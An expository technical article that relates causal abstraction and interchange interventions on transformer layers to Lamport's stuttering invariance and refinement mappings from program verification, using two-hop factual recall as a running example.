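# Stuttering invariance and the mapping of algorithm steps onto transformer layers

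## Background: algorithm steps, layers and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a neural network carries out a given algorithm. The analyst matches the algorithm's variables to places in the network, then swaps values at those places to see whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the match also has to preserve the order of the algorithm's steps across the network's layers, and one step may take a single layer on one input and four on another. Researchers in program verification, the field concerned with proving programs correct, faced a similar mismatch decades ago between short abstract descriptions and longer-running implementations. They addressed it with stuttering invariance, which lets an implementation take extra steps as long as those steps change nothing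 in the abstract description.

Suppose a language model completes the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) uses this prompt to illustrate a two-hop question, whose answer depends on two chained facts. An analyst believes that the model looks up the performer of Imagine, gets John Lennon, and then looks up Lennon's spouse. Lennon, the bridge entity, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the output alone cannot show whether the analyst is right. To test the belief in a 32-layer model, the analyst must say after which layer each lookup is complete.

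A model can also reach the right answer without any bridge entity. It might associate Imagine with Yoko Ono, or it might have stored "spouse of the performer" as one relation. To exclude guesses from association, Biran and colleagues discarded every question that a model answered correctly when given only "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This filter cannot exclude a stored composite relation, which is one reason to intervene inside the model as well.

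### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a fixed sequence of layers, and turns the results into a prediction of the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, followed by a small network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts read from the stream through a linear projection and add their result back to it. If x(l) stands for the stream at all positions after layer l, then

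x(l) = x(l−1) + f(l, x(l−1))

where f(l, ·) is whatever layer l computes. Because layers only add, what one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this kind of clearing. An analyst who finds "John Lennon" in the stream after layer 20 therefore knows that the lookup had happened by then, but not how much earlier.

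Each layer has its own weights, so f takes l as an argument. The same vectors can lead to different answers when they enter layer 6 and when they enter layer 26, because they pass through different functions and a different number of remaining layers. A full description of the computation's state therefore needs both the vectors and the layer's number. The layer state consists of the residual stream at all token positions after a given layer, together with that layer's number.

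Biran and colleagues showed how much depth matters with a method they call back-patching. They recorded the vector at one token position in a later layer, reran the same prompt, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. Across six models, this corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers to questions for which the model could recall both facts. They counted an answer as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so these figures are upper bounds on what a usable method could achieve. Still, they show that moving a vector to an earlier layer can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

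Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, investigated the same thing by training an 8-layer transformer on invented entities and relations. They gave it every individual fact but only some of the two-fact combinations. The network could answer new combinations when the second fact came from the group used in the training combinations, but it stayed near chance when the second fact had only appeared alone. Their explanation is that the lower layers could look up such a fact but the upper layers, where the second lookup has to happen, could not. They then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that one set of layers ran twice, and the network generalized on every test split. In such a looped network, layers 2 and 6 compute the same function, so the layer number carries less information than in a standard transformer, which has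 no loop.

### The algorithm as states and as a causal model

An algorithm can be written as a sequence of abstract states, each consisting of the values the algorithm holds between two steps. The two-hop lookup has three such states.

| Moment | Values held |
|---|---|
| Start | e0 = Imagine, r1 = performer, r2 = spouse |
| After the performer lookup | s1 = John Lennon, r2 = spouse |
| After the spouse lookup | answer = Yoko Ono |

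Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, treat each relation as a function from one entity to the next, so that a chain of any length is a repeated application of such functions. For two hops the whole algorithm is

s1 = r1(e0)

answer = r2(s1)

They also report that in longer chains a later entity can become readable in the network before an earlier one. They saw no such reversal in two-hop questions, so those are easier to start with.

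The same two equations also define a causal model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the values of its parents. Here the variables are e0, r1, r2, s1 and the answer. The mechanism for s1 applies r1 to e0, and the mechanism for the answer applies r2 to s1. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. If s1 is set to some other person and the other mechanisms are unchanged, the answer becomes that person's spouse, whatever song the prompt names.

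Both descriptions are necessary because each omits something the other includes. A sequence of states gives the order of events but not what would have happened under different conditions. Early philosophical accounts of what it takes for a physical system to run a computation required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which the transitions match. Objections known as triviality arguments persuaded many philosophers that such a mapping is too easy to find. Causal models add the missing counterfactuals but don't represent timing. The model above records that the answer depends on s1, but it would be the same whether the performer lookup took one layer or thirty.

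### Alignments and interchange interventions

An alignment maps each variable in the causal model to a set of network components, with a function that computes the variable's value from them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) requires that these sets not overlap, and it puts components that match no variable in a leftover set that the algorithm ignores. Components at different depths are distinct, even at the same token. For example, the residual stream at the token "Imagine" after layer 9 is a different component from the stream at that token after layer 10, so aligning s1 with either one also assigns it to a specific layer.

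Being able to read a value at some place in a network does not show that the network uses it there. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that adds three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two, so a probe (a small model trained to read information out of a network) recovers that sum perfectly. But the unit's output weights are zero, so it has no effect on the network's output.

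An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses a particular part of its activity to compute its output. The analyst runs the network on a base input, replaces that part with the corresponding activity from a source input, and compares the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap. Many researchers call the swap in the network activation patching. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), swapping the partial sum in the algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network keeps the partial sum at the aligned place, swapping the activity there must also produce 12.

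For the two-hop lookup, let the base be "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and the source "The birthplace of the director of Jaws is". On the source, s1 is Steven Spielberg. The swap takes s1 from the source and keeps r2, the spouse relation, from the base, so the algorithm predicts Spielberg's spouse, Kate Capshaw. On the network side the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Run the source and record the stream at the last token of "Jaws" after, say, layer 9.
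2. Run the base up to layer 9 and overwrite the stream at the last token of "Imagine" with the recorded vector.
3. Let the remaining layers run and read off the completion.

An output of "Kate Capshaw" counts as a match. "Yoko Ono" would mean that the swap made no difference, perhaps because attention had already carried Lennon's identity to another position, or because the model never used it. "Cincinnati", where Spielberg was born, would mean that the swap carried over the source's question as well as its entity. This could happen because "birthplace" comes before "Jaws" in the English sentence, so attention may already have copied it into the stream there. The invented data of Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by ordering the tokens e0, r1, r2. In such a network, attention cannot draw on later tokens, so the position that holds the bridge entity cannot yet contain r2.

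Zhang and colleagues ran a related swap on their 8-layer network. They took the vector for a bridge entity after layer 5, replaced it with the vector for the same entity from a different fact, and checked whether the answer stayed the same, as it should under the algorithm. Early in training it often changed, but the success rate rose as training went on, together with accuracy on unseen combinations. Putting random noise in the same place damaged the answer. So the later network uses that vector, and it represents an entity in much the same way whichever fact the entity comes from. Because the entity stayed the same, this swap could not show that a different entity would produce a different answer, as the Spielberg swap would.

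A single swap may succeed by luck. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions on which network and algorithm give the same output. For a set D of pairs of a base b and a source s, with one variable swapped,

IIA = (1 / |D|) × Σ 1[ N(b, s) = A(b, s) ], summed over all pairs (b, s) in D

where N(b, s) is the network's output on b after the swap from s, translated into the algorithm's vocabulary, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the same swap. The bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues state it more generally, as an average under any probability distribution over interventions. They also point out that when base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. Everything it adds comes from pairs that differ.

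### Distributed alignment search

A variable in an algorithm may be spread across several neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q" from two hidden units. The units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true). If the base's value of p is replaced with the source's, the algorithm outputs "true". Replacing the first hidden unit's value in the same way gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". This happens because the first unit mixes p and q, so the mismatch doesn't show that the network fails to implement the algorithm. If the pair is rotated back by 20 degrees, each coordinate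 equals one input, and swapping the first coordinate makes the network output "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. The analyst chooses the place in the network, including the layer, and the number of dimensions to give the variable. DAS runs the network on a base and a source input, rotates both vectors at that place with a matrix, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back, and continues the forward pass. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix to make the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, while the network's weights stay frozen. The result is a linear subspace for the variable, and everything outside it keeps its value from the base. In the Jaws example, a good subspace would copy Spielberg from the source but not "birthplace".

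The DAS search does not choose the layer, and the choice greatly affects IIA. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to BERT, a 12-layer language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their algorithm had two variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the word in the first sentence entails its replacement in the second. With 256 dimensions for each variable, the best IIA was 0.67 at layer 7, 1.00 at layer 9 and 0.86 at layer 11. They also found that DAS could not raise IIA in small untrained networks with random weights, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A high IIA from a very wide layer therefore needs to be compared with the result from an untrained network.

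### Counting steps and counting layers

Aligning the algorithm with a model requires choosing a layer for s1, which the algorithm does not specify. The algorithm has two steps, while LLaMA 3 8B has 32 layers and LLaMA 3 70B has 80. Biran and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which each entity becomes readable, using Patchscopes, a technique that inserts a vector into a different prompt and has the model describe the entity it encodes. On questions that the 8B model answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the final answer at layer 13.5. On questions it got wrong, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2. For the 70B model's correct answers, they were 27.1 and 30.7.

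By this measure, the performer lookup takes about nine layers in the smaller model and 27 in the larger one, while the spouse lookup takes only four or five more in either. These differences are rough, because each average covers only the questions on which the decoding worked, and these may not be the same questions for both entities. An entity may also be readable before the model uses it. Even so, the figures do not support a fixed number of layers per step, and the gap between right and wrong answers suggests that the number changes from question to question within one model. An analyst would need the step timing of each input, which is the list of layers after which each algorithm step is complete.

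## What stuttering invariance requires in program verification

Leslie Lamport introduced stuttering invariance in *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983). He usually explains it with two clocks. The first displays only the hour, and its specification (the abstract description that a correct hour clock must satisfy) is a machine that advances the hour by one at every step. The second displays hours and minutes, so it should also count as an hour clock. But Lamport (2008) points out in *The Specification Language TLA+* that a literal reading of the specification excludes the second clock, because its hour changes only on every 60th step.

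Between 11:00 and 12:00, the clock that shows hours and minutes takes 60 steps. The first 59 change only the minute, and the last changes the hour from 11 to 12. With the minutes covered, the display reads 11 for 60 states and then 12 for 60 more, but the literal specification of the hour-only clock requires 11, 12, 1. Lamport fixes this by letting the specification include any finite number of steps that leave the hour unchanged. The 59 minute ticks are then allowed, so the clock with minutes implements the hour-only clock.

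### Refinement mappings and stuttering steps

Verification researchers often describe a system as a state machine, with a set of initial states and a set of permitted steps from one state to another. A behavior is an infinite sequence of states that the machine can go through. If a program finishes, its last state repeats forever in the behavior.

To show that an implementation satisfies a specification, a researcher looks for a refinement mapping, a function f from implementation states to abstract states under which every implementation step is a legal abstract step or changes nothing. For the clocks, f(hour, minute) = hour. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, require four things of f:

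1. It preserves the visible part of the state, here the displayed hour.
2. It takes each initial state of the implementation to an initial state of the specification.
3. If the implementation can step from s to t, then either the specification can step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) = f(t).
4. It takes each complete behavior of the implementation to one that meets any further requirement in the specification, for example that the clock never stops.

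The first three need only a check of single states and single steps. The fourth concerns whole behaviors, so it takes a separate argument.

A stuttering step is an implementation step from state s to state t that leaves the abstract state unchanged, so that f(s) = f(t), where f maps implementation states to abstract states. Whether a step stutters depends on the specification. Going from 11:20 to 11:21 is a stuttering step under a specification that tracks only the hour, but not under one that includes minutes.

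A stuttering step may also do useful work. Lamport (2019), in *Hiding, Refinement, and Auxiliary Variables*, specifies a queue, where numbers join at the back and leave from the front, and implements it with two shorter queues. New numbers join the rear queue, and departing numbers leave from the front queue. In between, the system moves numbers one at a time from the head of the rear queue to the end of the front queue. The refinement mapping joins the two:

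f(front, rear) = front followed by rear

If the front queue holds 4 and the rear queue holds 7 and 2, the abstract queue is 4, 7, 2. After one move, the front queue holds 4 and 7 and the rear queue holds 2, so the abstract queue is still 4, 7, 2. Each such move is a stuttering step, but no number could ever leave the queue without these moves.

Two state sequences are stutter-equivalent if removing consecutive repetitions makes them identical. For example, the clock readings 11, 11, 12, 12, 12, 1 are stutter-equivalent to 11, 12, 1. But 11, 12, 11, 12 is not equivalent to 11, 12, because the repeated values are not next to each other. Abadi and Lamport collapse only finite runs of repetitions, so a clock that stays at 11 forever is not equivalent to one that eventually reaches 12.

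A property is stutter-invariant if, whenever it holds for one sequence, it holds for every stutter-equivalent sequence. "The hour never jumps from 11 to 1" is stutter-invariant, but "the hour is 3 after four steps" is not, because repeating a state can make it false.

### Why a specification should not count steps

Counting steps requires a clock that ticks once per step, but Lamport (2018) objects in *Stuttering Steps* that no single clock governs all systems. If each specification counted in its own ticks, it would be hard to say when one system implements another. Lamport compares a behavior to the frames of a video. A faster camera records the same state on more frames, but the video is still a valid one of the same system, so it should still satisfy the specification.

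His argument also depends on what a state includes. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) defines a state as an assignment of values to all possible variables, including those of other systems. Under that definition, a specification that required the minute to change at every step would imply that no clock in the universe displays seconds. Once specifications allow stuttering, implementation has a simple definition: one specification implements another if every behavior that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

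A stuttering-invariant specification cannot count consecutive steps that leave the state unchanged. If the specification of a queue records only the latest operation, removing two 7s in a row gives the same sequence, up to stuttering, as removing one 7 and waiting. Lamport fixes this in the queue example by giving each operation a marker that alternates between 1 and −1, so that every removal changes the recorded state. Likewise, when any algorithm repeats a step with the same result and the repetition matters, some value in the abstract state has to change each time.

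Temporal logic, which many researchers use to write specifications, can easily break stutter-invariance. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next" to ordinary logic. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University use a behavior in which x is 0, then 1, then 2. The formula "next, x = 1" is true because x is 1 in the second state. If the first state repeats, the sequence becomes 0, 0, 1, 2 and the formula becomes false, although the two sequences are stutter-equivalent. "Eventually x = 1" and "x = 0 until x = 1" are true of both sequences. The formula with "next" changes from true to false because "next" picks out a state by its position.

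Amir Pnueli, who brought temporal logic to computer science in 1977, used only the operator "forever". According to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), this was too weak to describe programs completely, and other researchers responded by adding operators such as "next", "until" and "since". Lamport's own logic keeps "forever" as its only temporal operator and adds formulas about pairs of successive states. In this logic, the hour clock starts at 12 and obeys

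always [ hr′ = hr + 1 ]_hr (with 1 following 12)

where hr is the hour before a step and hr′ the hour after it. The bracket with its subscript means "either this formula holds or hr is unchanged". A specification can therefore describe how the hour changes without fixing when it changes.

### A rank that forces progress

A specification that allows stuttering can also allow a system that never makes progress. For example, a faulty clock might go from 11:59 back to 11:00. Its hour never changes, so every step is a stuttering step, and the mapping f(hour, minute) = hour meets the first three of Abadi and Lamport's conditions. Only the fourth can exclude this clock, and only if the specification requires the hour to keep advancing. Lamport and Merz regard the permission to halt as a feature because it separates what a system may do, a safety property (nothing bad happens), from whether it keeps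 going, a liveness property (something good eventually happens).

Manolios, in *A Compositional Theory of Refinement for Branching Time*, makes progress part of the comparison with a relation called stuttering simulation. It relates an implementation state s to an abstract state w if the two look the same and every infinite path from s has a matching path from w. Two paths match if one can cut both into finite, non-empty segments so that every state in a segment of the first is related to every state in the corresponding segment of the second. For the working clock, each implementation segment has 60 states and each abstract segment has one. The faulty clock's path has no match because its first segment must end, and in the second segment the abstract clock has reached 12 while the faulty clock still displays 11.

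Matching infinite paths is awkward to check directly, so Manolios gives an equivalent rule about single steps. In its simplest form, where r(s) is the abstract state assigned to s, every implementation step from s to u has to satisfy one of two conditions:

(a) the specification can step from r(s) to r(u), or

(b) r(u) = r(s) and rank(u) < rank(s).

The researcher assigns each implementation state a rank from a well-founded order, which is an order with no infinite descending sequence. The natural numbers are an example, since counting down from any natural number must eventually stop.

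For the working clock, let the rank be 59 minus the minute. It is 59 at 11:00, falls by one at each tick, and reaches 0 at 11:59. The next tick cannot lower the rank, so it must satisfy (a), which it does because the hour changes from 11 to 12. The rank then returns to 59, which is allowed because (a) places no condition on the rank. A 12-hour clock has 720 states with one step from each, so the check consists of 708 steps under (b) and 12 under (a).

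No rank exists for the faulty clock, because the rank would have to fall at each of the 59 ticks from 11:00 to 11:59 and again at the tick back to 11:00, making the rank at 11:00 lower than itself. The same argument rules out every implementation that can wait forever, whether it repeats a loop or passes through an endless series of new states.

Weak simulation, another way of comparing systems, would accept the faulty clock. It treats some steps as internal and lets the specification match each of them by doing nothing, no matter how many occur in a row. If the minute ticks are internal, weak simulation accepts each one separately, without the rank that would connect it to the previous tick.

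A rank can be used even when there is no fixed limit on waiting. Suppose an implementation chooses any natural number n and then waits n steps before it acts. No natural number is large enough to be the rank of the state before the choice. Manolios therefore also allows infinite ordinals, which are larger than every natural number. The state before the choice gets the first infinite ordinal, ω, and the rank falls to n when the implementation chooses n.

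Manolios proves that the full version of the step rule holds exactly when a stuttering simulation exists, so a researcher who uses the rule misses no valid case. He also proves that the implementation inherits from the specification every property of the form "on every possible path, ..." that does not use "next".

### When a correct implementation has no refinement mapping

Abadi and Lamport call an implementation correct if the specification allows every visible behavior that the implementation can produce, whatever happens to the internal states. A refinement mapping is enough to prove this, but some correct implementations have no such mapping.

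A specification sometimes stores more information than its implementation. Lamport gives the example of a system that receives integers and outputs their average so far. The specification keeps a list of all the inputs, while the implementation keeps only their sum and count. After the inputs 4 and 6, the implementation has a sum of 10, a count of 2 and an output of 5. After 5 and 5, it is in the same state, but the specification's list is different, so no function can map that one implementation state to both specification states.

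A history variable solves this. It is an extra part of the implementation's state that records past events without affecting anything else. Here it holds the list of inputs, and the refinement mapping reads the abstract list from it. The variable exists only for the proof, so the running program does not need it.

The opposite problem arises when the specification makes a choice earlier than the implementation does. Abadi and Lamport describe a system that displays ten values, one after another. The specification chooses all ten before it displays any, and the implementation chooses each one when it displays it. Both can produce the same displays. But just before the first value appears, the abstract state contains ten values and the implementation's state contains none, so a mapping cannot compute those values from the implementation's state.

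Recording the past does not help here because the missing information is about the future. In a note on the Abadi and Lamport paper, Lamport recalls that Jim Saxe had found a simple example where history variables were not enough. Saxe handled it with a more complicated mapping rule. Lamport kept the ordinary rule and introduced the prophecy variable, an extra part of the state whose value matches what the implementation will do later. If the ten values are digits, the prophecy variable starts with any ten digits, and each step displays the next one. Every display that was possible before is still possible, and the mapping can now use the future digits because they are part of the state.

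A prophecy variable must not change what the system can do, so Abadi and Lamport allow it only finitely many values for each state of the original system. They show why with a machine that counts upward and may stop at any point or never. If a prophecy variable holds the number of counts still to come, and this can be any natural number, the machine has to stop eventually. The variable has therefore removed the behavior in which the machine counts forever.

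A refinement mapping can also fail to exist because the implementation takes fewer steps than the specification. Abadi and Lamport compare two clocks that display hours and minutes but hide the seconds. The specification advances by one second per step and the implementation by ten. Their visible behavior is the same, but theHH:MM display changes every sixty steps in the specification and every six in the implementation. A refinement mapping turns each implementation step into at most one abstract step, so it cannot turn six steps into sixty. Abadi and Lamport let prophecy variables add extra steps to the implementation. Lamport and Merz later used separate stuttering variables for this.

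### The Abadi–Lamport theorem

Suppose that S1 implements a specification S2, that S1 is machine-closed, and that S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism and is internally continuous. Abadi and Lamport proved that one can then always add a history variable to S1, and a prophecy variable to the result, so that a refinement mapping to S2 exists. These additions leave the visible behaviors of S1 unchanged.

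| Condition | Applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Machine closure | Implementation | Every finite run of the state machine is the beginning of some complete behavior that also meets the further requirements |
| Finite invisible nondeterminism | Specification | Any finite part of a visible behavior fits only finitely many sequences of internal states, ignoring repetitions |
| Internal continuity | Specification | If a complete behavior is illegal, its visible part and some finite portion of the whole are enough to show it |

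The proof constructs the mapping. The history variable h records the implementation's whole past. The prophecy variable p holds the beginning of an abstract behavior that looks the same as h from outside, and the mapping takes the implementation to the last abstract state in p:

f(s, h, p) = last(p)

Several beginnings of an abstract behavior may fit the same past, but only some of them may fit what comes next, so the prophecy variable p has to depend on the future. Finite invisible nondeterminism keeps the number of candidates finite, as the definition of a prophecy variable requires.

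Without machine closure, an implementation's state machine could permit every possible step, with all the restrictions placed in the further requirements. Checking steps one at a time would then fail on steps that never occur in any allowed behavior. History and prophecy variables cannot fix this, because they change only the state machine.

Internal continuity excludes, for example, the specification of a machine that counts upward and has a hidden flag, which is true if the count will stop and false if it will go on forever. Suppose the implementation counts in the same way but has no flag. A refinement mapping would have to set the flag correctly at the start, but any finite part of a run is compatible with both values. A prophecy variable with finitely many values per state cannot supply the correct value either.

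These conditions are easy to meet for safety properties. Abadi and Lamport show that every safety property has a specification with finite invisible nondeterminism, that safety properties are always internally continuous, and that every property has a machine-closed specification. A researcher who writes the specifications properly can therefore always prove safety with a refinement mapping. Abadi and Lamport did not know whether a similar result holds for arbitrary liveness properties.

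The theorem guarantees that suitable variables exist, but they can be hard to find. Lamport and Merz report that the original prophecy variables were challenging to define even in simple examples, and that they never managed it for a realistic one. Their newer version predicts which of a set of possible actions will happen next, such as which message the system will send, and they find it much easier to use.

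### Manolios's result without the conditions

Manolios proves that if one system refines another in his sense, a refinement map exists, without requiring machine closure, the other two conditions, or history and prophecy variables. This is possible partly because he defines refinement differently. Abadi and Lamport work in linear time, where a system is a set of infinite sequences, whereas Manolios works in branching time, where a system is a set of infinite trees and the choices still open at each state matter.

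In the example of the ten values, the implementation is correct in linear time because it can produce only displays that the specification allows, but it is incorrect in branching time because it still has many possible futures at a point where the specification has only one left. Branching time therefore doesn't count the example as a refinement, and the need for a prophecy variable doesn't arise. The two approaches agree for a deterministic implementation, since each state has only one future.

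Manolios also places weaker requirements on the map. Abadi and Lamport's refinement mapping must take steps to steps. Manolios's refinement map only has to pick, for each implementation state, one abstract state that simulates it, and the simulation may relate the same implementation state to other abstract states. He illustrates this with a three-bit counter that displays only its last bit, implemented by a single bit that alternates between 0 and 1. Suppose the map takes 0 to 000 and 1 to 001. When the bit goes from 1 back to 0, the map goes from 001 to 000, but the counter goes from 001 to 010. This violates Abadi and Lamport's third condition, and they would add a history variable. Stuttering simulation allows the step because 010 also displays 0 and so is related to the implementation state 0.

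The full step rule has a third case, in which the specification moves while the implementation stays still. A second rank keeps the number of such moves finite. With this case, the clock that advances by ten seconds needs no extra variable, because the one-second clock can take several hidden steps while the ten-second clock stays still.

Progress is also simpler to state in Manolios's approach. Abadi and Lamport allow infinite stuttering in every state machine, so they need a further requirement to exclude it. Manolios's specifications have no built-in stuttering, and the rank limits how long the implementation can stutter. He had used this approach to verify pipelined processors, which work on several instructions at once. The number of steps before such a processor completes an instruction cannot exceed the number of stages in its pipeline, so progress becomes a safety property.

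A researcher who cares only about linear time can still use the result, but must bring back something like a prophecy variable. Manolios adds an oracle variable, which records every choice that the implementation will make along an infinite path. With all choices fixed at the start, the tree no longer branches, and a refinement map exists whenever the specification allows every sequence that the implementation can produce. Abadi and Lamport had seen that they could drop both conditions on the specification if they allowed prophecy variables with infinitely many values. They thought this had little practical use, because one would first have to prove that the variable leaves the visible behaviors unchanged, which is the same kind of claim as the original one. An oracle variable avoids that difficulty, since it only records choices that the implementation could make anyway. But it may still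 hold an infinite amount of information about the future, so the theorem does not guarantee a map that is easy to write down.

Manolios lets the map change the visible values too, whereas Abadi and Lamport require it to preserve them. He needed this freedom for the processors, but he warns that a complicated map can bypass the verification problem. His example is a program that lists the natural numbers. If the map takes each number i to the i-th prime, the program counts as an implementation of one that lists the primes, even though only the map computes them. This is the difficulty behind the triviality arguments about physical computation. Manolios sets no formal limit on maps because he sees no way to say in advance which ones are reasonable. He recommends simple ones, such as a map that hides some of the implementation's variables and leaves the others unchanged.

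## What a fixed layer alignment assumes about timing

A refinement mapping takes any state of the implementation and returns an abstract state, so a researcher can apply it at any moment of a run. An alignment in causal abstraction is more rigid, because the analyst ties each variable to the same layers for every input. This assumes that, for each step of the algorithm, there is a layer at which the model has completed that step on every input and has not yet moved past it.

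### Constructive abstraction

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) introduced constructive abstraction, the relation behind such alignments. It holds between a detailed causal model (here the network) and a simpler one (here the algorithm). An alignment partitions the network's components into cells, one for each of the algorithm's variables and one for the leftover components, and has a reading function that computes each variable's value from its cell. Constructive abstraction also requires that intervening and reading commute, so the analyst can do them in either order and get the same result.

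Suppose an analyst puts Steven Spielberg into the cell for s1 while the network works on the question about the performer of Imagine. The analyst can let the network finish and then read off every variable. Alternatively, the analyst can set s1 to Steven Spielberg in the algorithm and run the algorithm instead. Both routes must lead to the same values:

read(N under i) = A under translate(i)

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm and i is any intervention on the network that the reading functions translate into an intervention on the algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define this translation only for interventions that set whole cells, so an intervention on half a cell has no counterpart in the algorithm. They also let a reading function be undefined for some values, whereas Beckers and Halpern require it to be defined for all values. The looser requirement suits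 neural networks because most possible vectors never occur on any input.

Geiger and colleagues prove that three simple operations are enough to build any alignment. A small network from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows all three. Its algorithm takes four bits and checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two results agree. The network has four inputs, two hidden rows of four units each, and an output. In the first hidden row, two units compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), and the other two do the same for x3 and x4. To get from this network to the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues need the following:

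- Marginalization removes components and connects their causes directly to their effects. It removes the whole second hidden row, which matches nothing in the algorithm.
- Variable merge combines several components into one variable. It joins the first two hidden units into a single variable with pairs of numbers as values, and does the same for the other two.
- Value merge treats several values of a variable as one. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different", while (0, 0) becomes "equal".

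Value merge works only if the merged values have the same effects. In this network they do, because the next row uses only the sum of the two units. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing three variables with their sum when two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

### Blocks of layers with fixed boundaries

Marginalization can remove a row of hidden units, so it can also remove whole layers of a transformer. Suppose an algorithm has three steps and a 12-layer network spends exactly four layers on each. The analyst aligns the states after the three steps with layers 4, 8 and 12 and marginalizes the other nine layers. Layers 5 to 8 then act as one mechanism:

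x(8) = F8(F7(F6(F5(x(4)))))

where x(l) is again the residual stream after layer l, and Fl is everything that layer l does to it. Variable merge turns the whole stream after layer 8 into one variable, and value merge groups the vectors that encode the same abstract state. If g4 and g8 are the reading functions for layers 4 and 8, and T2 is the second step of the algorithm, the commuting requirement becomes

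g8(x(8)) = T2(g4(x(4)))

for every x(4) that the network reaches, whether on an ordinary input or after a swap.

In program verification terms, layers 5, 6 and 7 are stuttering steps, and layer 8 performs the abstract step. A rank that falls by one per layer, from 3 after layer 4 to 0 after layer 7, shows that the stuttering ends. A fixed alignment can therefore absorb stuttering. In one respect it requires less than a refinement mapping, which must also return an abstract state after layer 6, when the network may have partly overwritten the old value without finishing the new one. Marginalization does not require an abstract state at that point.

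The blocks can differ in length. If the three steps take two, seven and three layers, the analyst uses layers 2, 9 and 12. But the boundaries have to be the same for every input, because the definition doesn't let the partition depend on the input. Recent work keeps this restriction. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls a map of this kind a "disjoint variable alignment" and builds several notions of causal abstraction on it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up for language models, in which the analyst picks a single layer and token position. The network and the algorithm must agree after a swap there for every pair of base and source inputs.

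### Two groups of inputs with different timing

A hypothetical six-layer network answers two-hop questions. It always looks up the bridge entity s1 before the answer, but it works faster on half of the questions (group A) than on the other half (group B).

| After layer | Group A holds | Group B holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question | the question |
| 2 | s1 | the question |
| 3 | s1 | the question |
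| 4 | the answer | s1 |
| 5 | the answer | s1 |
| 6 | the answer | the answer |

The step timing is (2, 4) for group A and (4, 6) for group B. With consecutive repetitions removed, both columns become "the question, s1, the answer", so both groups are stutter-equivalent to the algorithm.

The effect of a swap depends on where the network keeps its values, so suppose it has one slot for s1 and another for the answer. The first lookup writes s1 into its slot, overwriting anything already there. The second lookup reads s1, writes the answer, and empties the s1 slot. The question determines which layers perform these lookups, and swapping the s1 slot does not change which layers they are.

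If the question about Imagine is the base and the one about the director of Jaws is the source, the algorithm again predicts "Kate Capshaw". The analyst copies the s1 slot from the source to the base after one chosen layer. The network's behavior then depends on which groups the two questions belong to.

| Base | Source | Swap after layer 2 or 3 | Swap after layer 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Kate Capshaw | Yoko Ono |
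| A | B | no valid answer | Yoko Ono |
| B | A | Yoko Ono | no valid answer |
| B | B | Yoko Ono | Kate Capshaw |

The failures have different causes. After layer 2, a source from group B has an empty slot, so swapping it into a base from group A leaves the model with no person whose spouse it can look up. For a base from group B, the model has not yet done the first lookup, which will overwrite whatever the analyst put in the slot with John Lennon. After layer 4, the model already has the answer for a base from group A, so the swap is too late to change it.

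If the groups are the same size and pairs are drawn independently, each row of the table covers a quarter of the pairs. IIA is therefore 25% at layers 2 to 5 and 0% at layers 1 and 6, where a swap copies one empty slot onto another. IIA is this low even though every input follows the algorithm. Matching the swaps to each input's timing would avoid these failures.

If a share p of the inputs belongs to group A, both members of a pair come from group A with probability p² and from group B with probability (1 − p)². The best layer's score is the larger of these two probabilities.

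| Share in group A | IIA at layers 2–3 | IIA at layers 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% |

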